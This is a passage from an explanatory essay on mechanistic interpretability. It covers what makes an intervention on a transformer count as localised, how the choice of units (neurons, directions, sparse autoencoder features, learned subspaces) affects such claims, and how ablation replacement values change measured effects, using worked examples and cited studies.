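# Localised and distributed control of model behaviour: what counts as evidence that an intervention is localised

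## What is done to the network, and what "localised" can mean

Localisation is the attempt to identify which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, such as completing "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", or refusing a harmful request. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers in this field rely mainly on interventions, in which they change one part of the network, run it, and measure how the output changes. When the behaviour changes, they often conclude that it "is located" in the part they changed.

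That conclusion is sometimes right, but whether it follows depends on what "located" means. Researchers use the word for at least three claims that need different evidence.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, set out the standard anatomy. Each position starts with a vector that encodes its token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. If x is the state that enters a layer and x′ the state that leaves it, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

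x′ = x + A(x) + M(x + A(x))

Here A is the layer's attention block and M is its MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward network). The attention block consists of several *attention heads*. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their transformed states, and adds the result to the state at that position. Information moves between positions only through attention. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the *neurons*.

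After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by another matrix to get a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Researchers often measure a behaviour by a *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If the logit for "German" is 2 higher than the logit for "English", its probability is about 7.4 (e²) times as high.

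Five kinds of intervention recur in the literature. Ablation replaces a component's output with a value meant to carry no information about the input, such as zero or an average. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another, for instance from a prompt about Bill Gates into the prompt about Merkel. Causal tracing, the method of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), corrupts the input and then restores single internal states to see which recover the answer. Steering adds a fixed vector, the steering vector, to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. Weight editing changes some of the stored parameters, so the change applies to every later prompt.

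### Three claims

The *site* of an intervention is the part of the network it acts on: a head, a neuron, a layer, a direction, or a block of weights. An intervention has a *localised site* if it acts on few units, counted by a stated rule, though deciding what to count as a unit is hard. It has a *localised effect* if it changes the target behaviour and little else. A behaviour has a *localised mechanism* if, in the unmodified network, the computation behind it depends on few units.

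The claims about site and effect describe an experiment, whereas the claim about mechanism describes the network when nobody is experimenting on it. The mechanism claim therefore follows from the other two only with a further premise. It is also the loosest of the three, because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes, interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

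An intervention's site can be small, its effect narrow, or the mechanism behind the behaviour compact, without the other two being true. Suppose many heads across many layers jointly produce a model's refusals, and a researcher adds an enormous random vector to the residual stream at one layer. The refusals stop because the model now outputs gibberish. The site is tiny, but the effect covers everything the model does, and the mechanism is as widespread as before. Now suppose the researcher changes every weight in a model very slightly, penalising any change to other answers, until the model gives a new mother tongue for Merkel. The effect is narrow, but the site is the whole network, and the original fact may have depended on many layers. In a third case, a single head copies a name, and the researcher ablates every head in a dozen layers. Copying fails along with much else, and the ablation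 is too broad to show that the mechanism was compact.

Experiments on zebra finches illustrate the gap between effect and mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, report that suddenly silencing a song region in the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, while permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. Their explanation is that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so the damage to the song reflects that disturbance as well as whatever the region contributes.

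Hu and colleagues also separate causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what operation the component performs) and from organisation (how the components depend on one another). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, makes the similar point that finding the module or layer does not explain the mechanism. Even a true claim of localised mechanism therefore establishes only where the computation happens, not how it works.

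### One vector that controls every behaviour

The gap between site and mechanism is widest at the very end of the network. Take any two prompts, A and B. Run the model on B and save the state h that the last layer leaves at the last position. Then run the model on A and, just before the output step, put the saved state in place of A's own. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the output step as

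p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

where LN is a normalisation and W is the fixed matrix that produces the logits. Nothing on the right depends on the prompt except h. So the model, running on A, now makes exactly the prediction it would have made for B. The swap works whether the prompts differ in a fact, a language, a sum or a request that the model would refuse.

This site is localised, since it is one vector at one position in one layer, and it transfers the whole logit difference. It would do so whether one head produced the whole effect or ten thousand neurons each contributed a little. Full control from a single site is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a localised mechanism.

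The control lasts for one token because no later layer carries the patched state to other positions. To hold the behaviour for a whole sentence, the researcher has to patch again at each step. Full control is similarly trivial at any earlier layer if the researcher patches the states entering it at *all* positions, since everything above that layer depends on the prompt only through those states. Recovering the answer this way at every layer only confirms the network's architecture.

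Experimenters recognise the problem when it is this obvious. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four models and finds two sites that matter for recalling facts, an early one at the last token of the subject's name and a late one at the answer position. The paper treats the late site as expected, because the model's prediction comes out there, and studies the early one. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports a clearer case in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. With one test case in the input, patching a single position out of 265, the one holding the label to be predicted, recovered 100% of the effect. The paper calls this a sanity check. With 64 test cases, no position recovered more than a little of the effect, and the one that recovered the most was not a label position.

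Control from the last position is evidence of localisation only below the last layer, where later attention heads could still bring in information from other positions and undo the patch's effect. The strength of that evidence depends on how early in the stack the control appears. The architecture partly explains why control appears at the last position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only this position has access to the entire prompt, so a computation that needs the entire prompt naturally ends up there. The useful question is whether the model computes the answer at that position or computes it elsewhere and copies it there.

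Two studies of arithmetic in Llama models show how to test whether a model computes its answer at the last position. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) looks at calendar problems, in which the model has to count forward from a given weekday. The answer appears at the last position around layer 18. Patching at layer 15, however, changes the number of days to count but not the starting day, which reaches the last position only later. Since the two arrive separately, the model must combine them there. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) starts from a patching result on three-digit addition, but notes that patching alone does not prove that the later attention blocks are idle. It therefore zeroes the output of every attention block from a chosen layer to the top. Accuracy collapsed when the zeroing started at layer 16 or below, but hardly changed when it started at layer 17 or above. Without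 attention, information cannot move between positions, so the remaining computation has to happen at the last one.

The second experiment reverses the final-state trick. Its site is very large (all the attention in up to sixteen layers), but it still supports a claim about where the unmodified network does the addition, because it rules out an alternative. That claim is only about position, since the addition could be spread across any number of neurons in the sixteen remaining MLP layers.

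### Distributed, redundant, shared

People use "distributed" for several ways a behaviour can fail to be localised. In the strict sense, a computation is *distributed* when many units share it and each contributes a small part of the effect. A behaviour is *redundant* when any of several sites can carry it, so removing one may change nothing. Ablating units one at a time cannot distinguish the two, because both give small effects everywhere. Ablating more and more units together can distinguish them, because damage to a distributed computation grows as more units are removed, while a purely redundant behaviour changes little until the last copy is removed and then disappears at once.

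Hu and colleagues describe an experiment of this sort by Li and co-workers (2016) on mice planning a movement. Neurons in both halves of a motor region hold the plan during a delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not return to that pattern before the delay ended. Together, the results suggest that the halves are coupled, partly redundant modules, either of which can restore the other. Silencing only one half at a time might have implied that neither mattered much.

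Language models can show both properties in the same behaviour. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for what they call minimal paths. A minimal path is a set of layers that processes a name well enough for the model to answer a question about its bearer, and from which no layer can be dropped. One fact may have several such paths, of different lengths. They sent the vector for "Angela Merkel" through a few chosen layers and gave the skipped layers values from a prompt about someone else. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. A greedy search then skipped as many layers as it could at each step. Over 2,000 facts per model, the resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial embedding as a step. For 80.1% of the facts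 in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, a second search that could end deeper in the network found a different path that also worked.

Both labels in the title need some care. Every layer on a minimal path is essential, because removing any one of them loses the answer. This differs from an arrangement of many units with small shares, although it equally rules out the idea that one layer holds the fact. The second path only has to differ from the first to count as redundancy, so the two can share a layer, and both fail if that layer does. The results also depend on the search procedure. When Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers a repeat of the last processed state instead of a stranger's, the second paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. They also say it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper paths in ordinary runs or merely could. If it never does, the redundancy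 shows only what interventions can achieve, and the ordinary mechanism may be the short path alone.

Units can also be *shared with other behaviours*, which matters for localised effect. A mechanism may be compact and shared, like a single head that serves five tasks, or widespread and unshared. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on two families of puzzles. Each puzzle required the network to say whether certain bits in a string contained an odd number of ones, and no two basic puzzles used the same bits. They then removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least to one family, until brief retraining could only just restore performance on that family. The retrained network could often still partly solve the other family too. The two skills were entangled in the same neurons, but the degree of entanglement varied greatly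 with the random seed, and in some networks they were separate.

Michaud and colleagues also forced a separation by training the network further on one family, with a penalty that drives whole neurons to zero. The resulting sparse network had robustly lost the other family. But the extra training created that compact arrangement, so it does not show where the original network did the computation.

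### Localisation as a curve

There is no natural cut-off between "few units" and "many", so it makes more sense to treat localisation as a matter of degree and plot the size of the effect against the number of units allowed. Here are two such curves, with invented numbers, for a network of 1,000 units. For each number of units, the researcher keeps the best set of that size, replaces all the others, and records how much of the behaviour remains.

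| Units allowed | Steep curve | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ████ 40% | 0.1% |
| 5 | ████████ 80% | 0.5% |
| 10 | █████████ 90% | 1% |
| 100 | ██████████ 100% | █ 10% |
| 500 | ██████████ 100% | █████ 50% |
| 1,000 | ██████████ 100% | ██████████ 100% |

On the steep curve, ten units produce nearly all of the effect, so the behaviour is localised for practical purposes. On the flat curve, every unit contributes an equal thousandth of the effect. A researcher who reported only that "100 units suffice" in the first network, or that "100 units matter" in the second, would hide this difference.

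Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods, draw curves like these for real models. Their units are the connections between components, and a chosen subset of them is a *circuit*. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that does nothing scores 0 and one that matches the full model scores 1. They measure f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and compute the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Smaller is better. The invented steep curve above would score about 0.008 and the flat one 0.5.

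One of the tasks, indirect object identification, is to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The best methods score between 0.01 and 0.03 on it across four models, while random circuits score around 0.7. This is strong evidence that a small part of each network suffices for this narrow task. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the best score in Llama 3.1 8B is 0.18, against 0.74 for random circuits. This suggests that answering science questions takes more of the network, but a search that missed the best circuits would also raise the score, so a flat curve does not rule out a small set that works.

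The final-state example also shows why the curve needs the right units. If copying in a finished internal state counted as using one unit, the last token's final state would give a perfectly steep curve for every behaviour. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by requiring the circuit to compute the answer from the original prompt, while everything outside the circuit runs on values from a different prompt.

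Scores also depend on the counting rule. The benchmark counts a whole component as equal to all its outgoing connections, and one neuron as the corresponding fraction. For the same task in GPT-2 Small, one attribution method scores 0.03 when it selects connections and 0.38 when it selects whole components, largely because each whole component counts for so much under that rule. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) keeps both the area measures and the counting rule, so its entries are comparable with the benchmark. Curves from different laboratories may not be comparable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the network often shift faithfulness scores significantly.

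### Representational, causal and editable localisation

A survey preprint from August 2026, not peer reviewed, distinguishes three kinds of localisation by the evidence for each. Knowledge has *representational* localisation if a stated readout, such as a small classifier, can reliably recover it from a few units. It has *causal* localisation if interventions on a few units change its expression in specified ways. It has *editable* localisation if an update confined to a small region of the model's own weights can change it while keeping side effects within bounds. The survey sensibly requires each claim to state a budget and counting rule.

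These categories do not correspond one to one with the three claims about site, effect and mechanism. Representational localisation involves no intervention, so it establishes none of them, though it may suggest where to intervene. Hu and colleagues cite an example from human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person categorises it. Causal localisation combines a localised site with a demonstrated effect, but that effect counts as localised only if the researcher has also checked other behaviours. Editable localisation requires a localised site among the weights and, because it limits side effects, a localised effect.

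None of the three categories guarantees a localised mechanism. The survey acknowledges this for editing, where a successful update shows that editing a region can change the knowledge, not that the knowledge was stored there. The same is true of causal results until someone shows that the site is responsible for the behaviour in ordinary runs. Evidence on how the categories relate is thin. Of the 96 papers in the survey, 79 bear on at least one category, but most direct comparisons are between causal and editable localisation, and the survey found no study that rigorously measured all three together.

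## Localised in which units

A curve of effect against number of units depends on what counts as a unit. Mueller and colleagues counted connections between components. Other researchers count neurons, directions in activation space, or entries in a learned dictionary. The same computation in the same network can involve ten units of one kind and several hundred of another, and both counts can be correct. A claim that a behaviour is localised is therefore incomplete without the type of unit.

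### Two neurons, one direction

Take two neurons with activations h₁ and h₂. Suppose the network writes a variable v along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and a second variable u along (1, −1)/√2, so that

h₁ = (v + u)/√2 and h₂ = (v − u)/√2

Later layers recover v as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and u as (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

A researcher now patches neuron 1 from a run in which v is 1 into a run in which v is 0, with u at 0 in both. Later layers then receive v as 1/2, half of the full change, and u as 1/2, although u was 0 in both runs. Patching neuron 2 instead also changes v to 1/2, but it changes u to −1/2. When neurons are the units, v therefore looks spread across both neurons and entangled with u.

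Rotating the axes by 45° leaves the network unchanged and gives new coordinates y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which are v and u. Patching y₁ transfers all of v and leaves u alone, so the patch changes both neurons but only along one direction.

Some parts of a network favour particular axes. An MLP layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before that step would change what the layer computes. This can lead training to align variables with neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such non-linear step. Components read from it and write to it through matrices, which could absorb a rotation (again ignoring the rescaling), so nothing in that design makes one coordinate a more natural unit than any other direction.

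### More features than neurons

A rotation can give two variables an axis each, but it cannot do so for three variables in two neurons. A network can still store all three if they are rarely active together. Place them 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A variable's reading is the dot product of the state with that variable's direction, with negative results set to zero. If only the first variable is active, with value 1, the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are both active, each reads as 1/2 instead of 1. The scheme works as long as variables are rarely active together.

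This is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features (the variables it keeps track of) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in small networks but cautioned that it was very unclear what carries over to real ones. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things does not prove superposition, since the 45° example has such a neuron without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features, not the behaviour of neurons.

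In both examples a variable occupies several neurons and a single direction. A variable that is not sparse in neurons can therefore still be localised, but in a direction that does not line up with the neuron axes. Under superposition, however, intervening on one direction can also affect a variable that the intervention was not meant to change. For example, when the first variable is 1, adding f₂ to the state reduces the reading of that variable to 1/2.

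### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer uses to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons.

It does the sum with angles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine them through the identity

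cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

and its counterpart for the sine. Finally, each candidate answer c receives a logit built from cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which peaks when c is the right answer. A single frequency would give a very weak preference, because the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network adds up five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer.

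This computation is distributed across neurons but uses few frequencies. A formula in a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activity for 433 of the 512 neurons, so most of the layer takes part. The network uses only five of the 56 available frequencies. Each frequency needs one direction for its cosine and one for its sine, making ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of neuron activations. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions, the network's loss (its prediction error) fell by half. When they removed only those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing all answers with equal probability.

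Neurons are a meaningful unit here, because most of them serve a single frequency. For example, a cluster of 44 neurons serves frequency 14. A researcher who happened to group the neurons by frequency would find the same structure while still working in the neuron basis.

Not every network trained on modular addition can be described this compactly. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that one-layer MLPs trained on addition modulo n use ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies. For n = 113, that is all 56 frequencies, so counting in frequencies would save little.

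### Learning the subspace

Nanda and colleagues could try a basis that suited the task, but usually nobody knows which basis to try. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed learning the basis with a method called *distributed alignment search*, described in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, with a named intermediate variable. Given a base input and a source input, the algorithm determines what the answer to the base would be if the variable had the value it takes on the source. The method then runs the network on both inputs, multiplies both hidden states by a rotation matrix, replaces a few of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, with the network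 frozen, until the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The rate of agreement is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Geiger and colleagues set the number of coordinates by hand, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network with 16 neurons per layer, trained to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. The best accuracy from searching for groups of first-layer neurons corresponding to these two checks was 0.60, and forcing the learned solution onto the neuron axes gave 0.73. Learned subspaces did much better, scoring 0.88 with one direction per check, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. The perfect score is the least informative about how compactly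 the layer represents the checks, because eight directions for each check use up the whole layer. All these learned scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used for the search.

A subspace that behaves like a variable may still contain something else. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it by a single word. A 256-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional state behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second". But a second rotation, inside that subspace, divided it almost perfectly into one part for each word. The subspace held the two words, and the model had not yet computed the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs, a similar attempt to extract the first object from the subspace for "the first pair matches" did no better than chance, which is good evidence that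 this network computes the match.

### Dictionary features

Distributed alignment search looks for units that suit one hypothesis about one behaviour. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for units without any particular behaviour in view. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

with most of the weights z at zero. The dictionary has many more directions than x has dimensions, as superposition requires. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The activations there have 2,304 dimensions, the dictionary has 73,728 directions, and in the main comparison about 160 of them are active at a time.

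Researchers value these directions, also called features, because many seem to have a recognisable meaning. Early studies found features for DNA sequences and for legal terminology. Features also allow fairly precise interventions. In one benchmark, a search picks which feature weights to copy from "Tokyo" into "Paris". The aim is for the model to place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the target and at preserving the rest. The fully trained dictionary on layer 12 scored 0.72.

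The number of features a concept takes depends on the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes dictionaries that split one concept over several features. It also describes dictionaries in which a specialised feature replaces a broader one in some cases, so the broad feature can be inactive even when the information is present. An autoencoder's settings can also affect how many features it recovers. In a synthetic experiment that the survey reports, one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the true features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50.

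### When any units will do

All three cases look compact only after a change of units. If a researcher may choose any units, compactness is trivial to achieve. For example, the logit difference between "German" and "English" is the dot product of the normalised final state with one fixed direction, the difference between two rows of the output matrix. Every choice between two tokens is therefore one-dimensional at the end of the network, however many heads and neurons contributed to it.

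Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turned this worry into a theorem about searches like Geiger's. They replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible map, which may bend the space of activations as well as turn it. They then proved that *any* algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with *any* network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
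- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

This is roughly because a hidden state that differs for every input identifies the input. A flexible enough map can identify the input from the hidden state, put the variable's value in the coordinates the researcher has reserved for it, and, after the swap, return a hidden state that leads to the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

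The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. When they used a rotation on the pair-comparison task, accuracy dropped sharply by the third layer, which would suggest that the separate checks happen early in the network. With a non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the checks happen. Even an untrained, randomly initialised network reached over 80%.

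They then studied indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task, in four small Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and followed the largest through its training. Only the two larger models learned the task. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, they could align this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect accuracy at every step, including those before the model had learned any of the task.

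Some attempts failed. In the comparison of pairs, an algorithm that only copies the first object stayed near 50% under every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map having too little capacity. The practical danger is therefore somewhat smaller than the theorem suggests, though it grows as the map becomes more powerful.

### Random dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders use only linear sums of directions, but a dictionary of 73,728 entries gives them many directions to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when most of its units are wrong. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder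 explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%.

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, they trained autoencoders with one part held at or near its random starting values. One version froze the dictionary directions. A softer version let each direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or more. A third froze the weights that decide when each feature is active. These are the headline scores for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

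| Measure | Fully trained | Best constrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last two rows come from different versions. The frozen dictionary did well at predicting concepts but scored only about 0.55 to 0.59 on changing facts. That is a weak result if the score is a plain average, because an edit that does nothing would then get 0.5. The 0.73 belongs to the softer version, which is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 learned in training. Across layers and models, full training was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and in 20 of 30 on changing facts.

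"Match" is therefore too strong as a general description, but the result still makes a good score weaker evidence that an autoencoder has found the right units. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the benchmarks rather than a judgement on sparse autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite related work by Heap and co-workers, in which autoencoders trained on randomly initialised language models got aggregate scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real models in several settings.

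### What restrains the choice

The simplest restraint is to fix the units before looking at the behaviour. Heads and neurons are set by the architecture. The Fourier frequencies in the addition network come from standard mathematics and have no parameters to fit, which makes "five of 56" a strong result. A sparse dictionary trained on general text is also fixed in advance, but the choice of features from it is not. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A claim should therefore state the size of the dictionary as well as the number of features used. Fixing the units also has a drawback, since a search confined to neurons would have missed the two checks that Geiger and colleagues found.

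When researchers learn the units, they can limit the class of maps. Rotations are far more restrictive than arbitrary invertible maps, and in the 410-million Pythia model the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance as it trained. But rotations still leave many numbers to set, 767 to choose one direction in a 768-dimensional state and 131,072 to choose a 256-dimensional subspace. Geiger and colleagues could not align their algorithm with small random networks, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. A learned linear subspace can also change the answer through a route that ordinary inputs do not use, and a linear search may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and advise restricting it to linear functions only where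 there is reason to think the variable is encoded linearly.

Held-out inputs can test the map a search returns, provided that they differ from the training inputs in the right respect. The non-linear maps for the Mary-and-John task did well on new sentences containing familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues learned and tested the map on completely different sets of names. A map that had captured how the model represents the order of two names should not depend on which names they are.

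## Ablation and the value put in a component's place

An experimenter who ablates a component has to replace its output with another value, which later layers process just as they would the original. The measured effect is therefore the effect of switching from the original value to the replacement, so the same attention head can look essential with one replacement and unimportant with another.

### The common replacements

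A(x) is a component's output on prompt x, and M(x, a) is the model's prediction on x when the experimenter sets that output to a. In an ordinary run, a is A(x). X′ is another prompt, drawn at random from the same set as x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) writes the common ablation methods in this form and adds a new one, optimal ablation.

| Ablation | Prediction | Removes | Keeps |
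|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) | The whole output, including any part that never varies | Nothing |
| Mean | M(x, average of A(X′)) | Differences between prompts | The average output |
| Resample | M(x, A(X′)) | The link to this prompt | Whatever is the same on every prompt |
| Counterfactual | M(x, A(π(x))) | Whatever differs between x and its partner π(x) | Whatever they share |
| Optimal | M(x, a*) | Differences between prompts | A constant chosen to disturb the model least |

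Here π is a rule that turns a prompt into a partner with the relevant information changed, for instance by swapping in new names. The constant a* is the value of a that minimises the *ablation loss gap*,

G(a) = average over prompts X of L(M(X, a), M(X, A(X)))

where L measures how far the ablated prediction is from the original one. Li and Janson use the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. No formula gives a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

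Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are *total*, because the replacement carries no information about x. Counterfactual ablation is *partial*, because π derives the partner from x and the two may share useful information. In Li and Janson's example for the Mary-and-John task, a prompt in which Alice and Bob find a bone and Alice gives it away becomes one in which Charlie and David find it and Charlie gives it away. The person named first is the giver in both prompts. A head that encodes only the position of the repeated name would have the same output on both, so its gap under this ablation would be zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* uses partner prompts with three different names, none of them repeated, so the same head could show an effect there.

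A mean can also carry information about a prompt by accident. Li and Janson average activations separately at each token position. When prompts differ in length, only the longest one reaches the final positions, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. To avoid this, they pool the later positions.

### Worked example: a constant output

Suppose two heads feed a decision

D = h₁ + h₂ − 200

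and the model answers "yes" when D is positive and "no" when it is negative. The right answer is the sign s, which is +1 or −1 equally often. One head outputs h₁ = 100 + s and the other always outputs h₂ = 100. In an ordinary run D = s, and the model is always right.

Setting h₁ to zero makes D = −100 on every prompt, so the model always answers "no" and is right half the time. Setting h₂ to zero makes D = s − 100, which is −99 or −101, so the model again always answers "no". Judged by accuracy under zero ablation, the two heads are equally important.

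Mean ablation distinguishes h₁, which carries information about s, from h₂, which does not. Setting h₁ to its mean of 100 gives D = 0, which leaves no basis for an answer, while setting h₂ to its mean of 100 changes nothing.

The zero-ablation result is still true of this network, because the −200 works only if the heads together supply about 200. The network needs h₂, but only as a constant, which a stored number could replace. The drop in accuracy would therefore mislead a researcher who wants to know where the model works out s.

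The same ambiguity arises in a network whose algorithm researchers know in advance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines a small transformer that the Tracr compiler builds from a program, without training. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The connection from the input to one attention head matters only because it carries the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection removes this information, whereas resampling replaces it with identical information.

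An earlier study included this connection in the true circuit, and its three search algorithms, all based on resampling, failed to recover that circuit fully. They fell short because resampling requires a different circuit. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* used that circuit as the standard and adapted two of the algorithms to score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

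The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task. In the Mary-and-John task, the model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Every prompt in the set should be followed by a name, so mean ablation preserves the first piece of information, and a search can leave out the components that produce it. The paper recommends zero ablation if the circuit should include those components. Averaging over a wider range of text, most of which is not followed by a name, might also bring them into the circuit without inserting an arbitrary zero.

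Zero would be a neutral replacement if the model had learned to treat it as one, which can be achieved by training with dropout, where random activations are set to zero. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages computation to spread across many components. Zero ablation is therefore more accurate in a model trained this way, but the model's behaviour is harder to localise.

### Deletion and spoofing

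Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the prompt that later layers would have used. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information. The false information may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with what the other components supply and produce a combination that never arose in training.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and a single component that distinguishes them. It outputs probabilities of (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. If the component's information were missing, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), and the KL divergence from the original prediction would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, this removes the same information, but the model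 assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

Only deletion indicates how much the component's information matters, so Li and Janson look for the replacement with the least spoofing. They show that optimal ablation has the smallest gap of any replacement that ignores the prompt, including zero, the mean and a resampled value. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the prompt, the expected gap is an average of G(a) over the values drawn. That average cannot be lower than the minimum of G, which optimal ablation reaches by using a*.

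Any excess over the optimal gap cannot come from lost information, because a* contains no information about the prompt either. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt.

### Worked example: an average that never occurs

The mean is a safer choice than zero in the sum above, but it can mislead too. Let

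D = s·h²

where s is again the right answer and reaches the decision by another route. The component's output h is +1 or −1 at random, whatever the prompt. Since h² is always 1, D = s.

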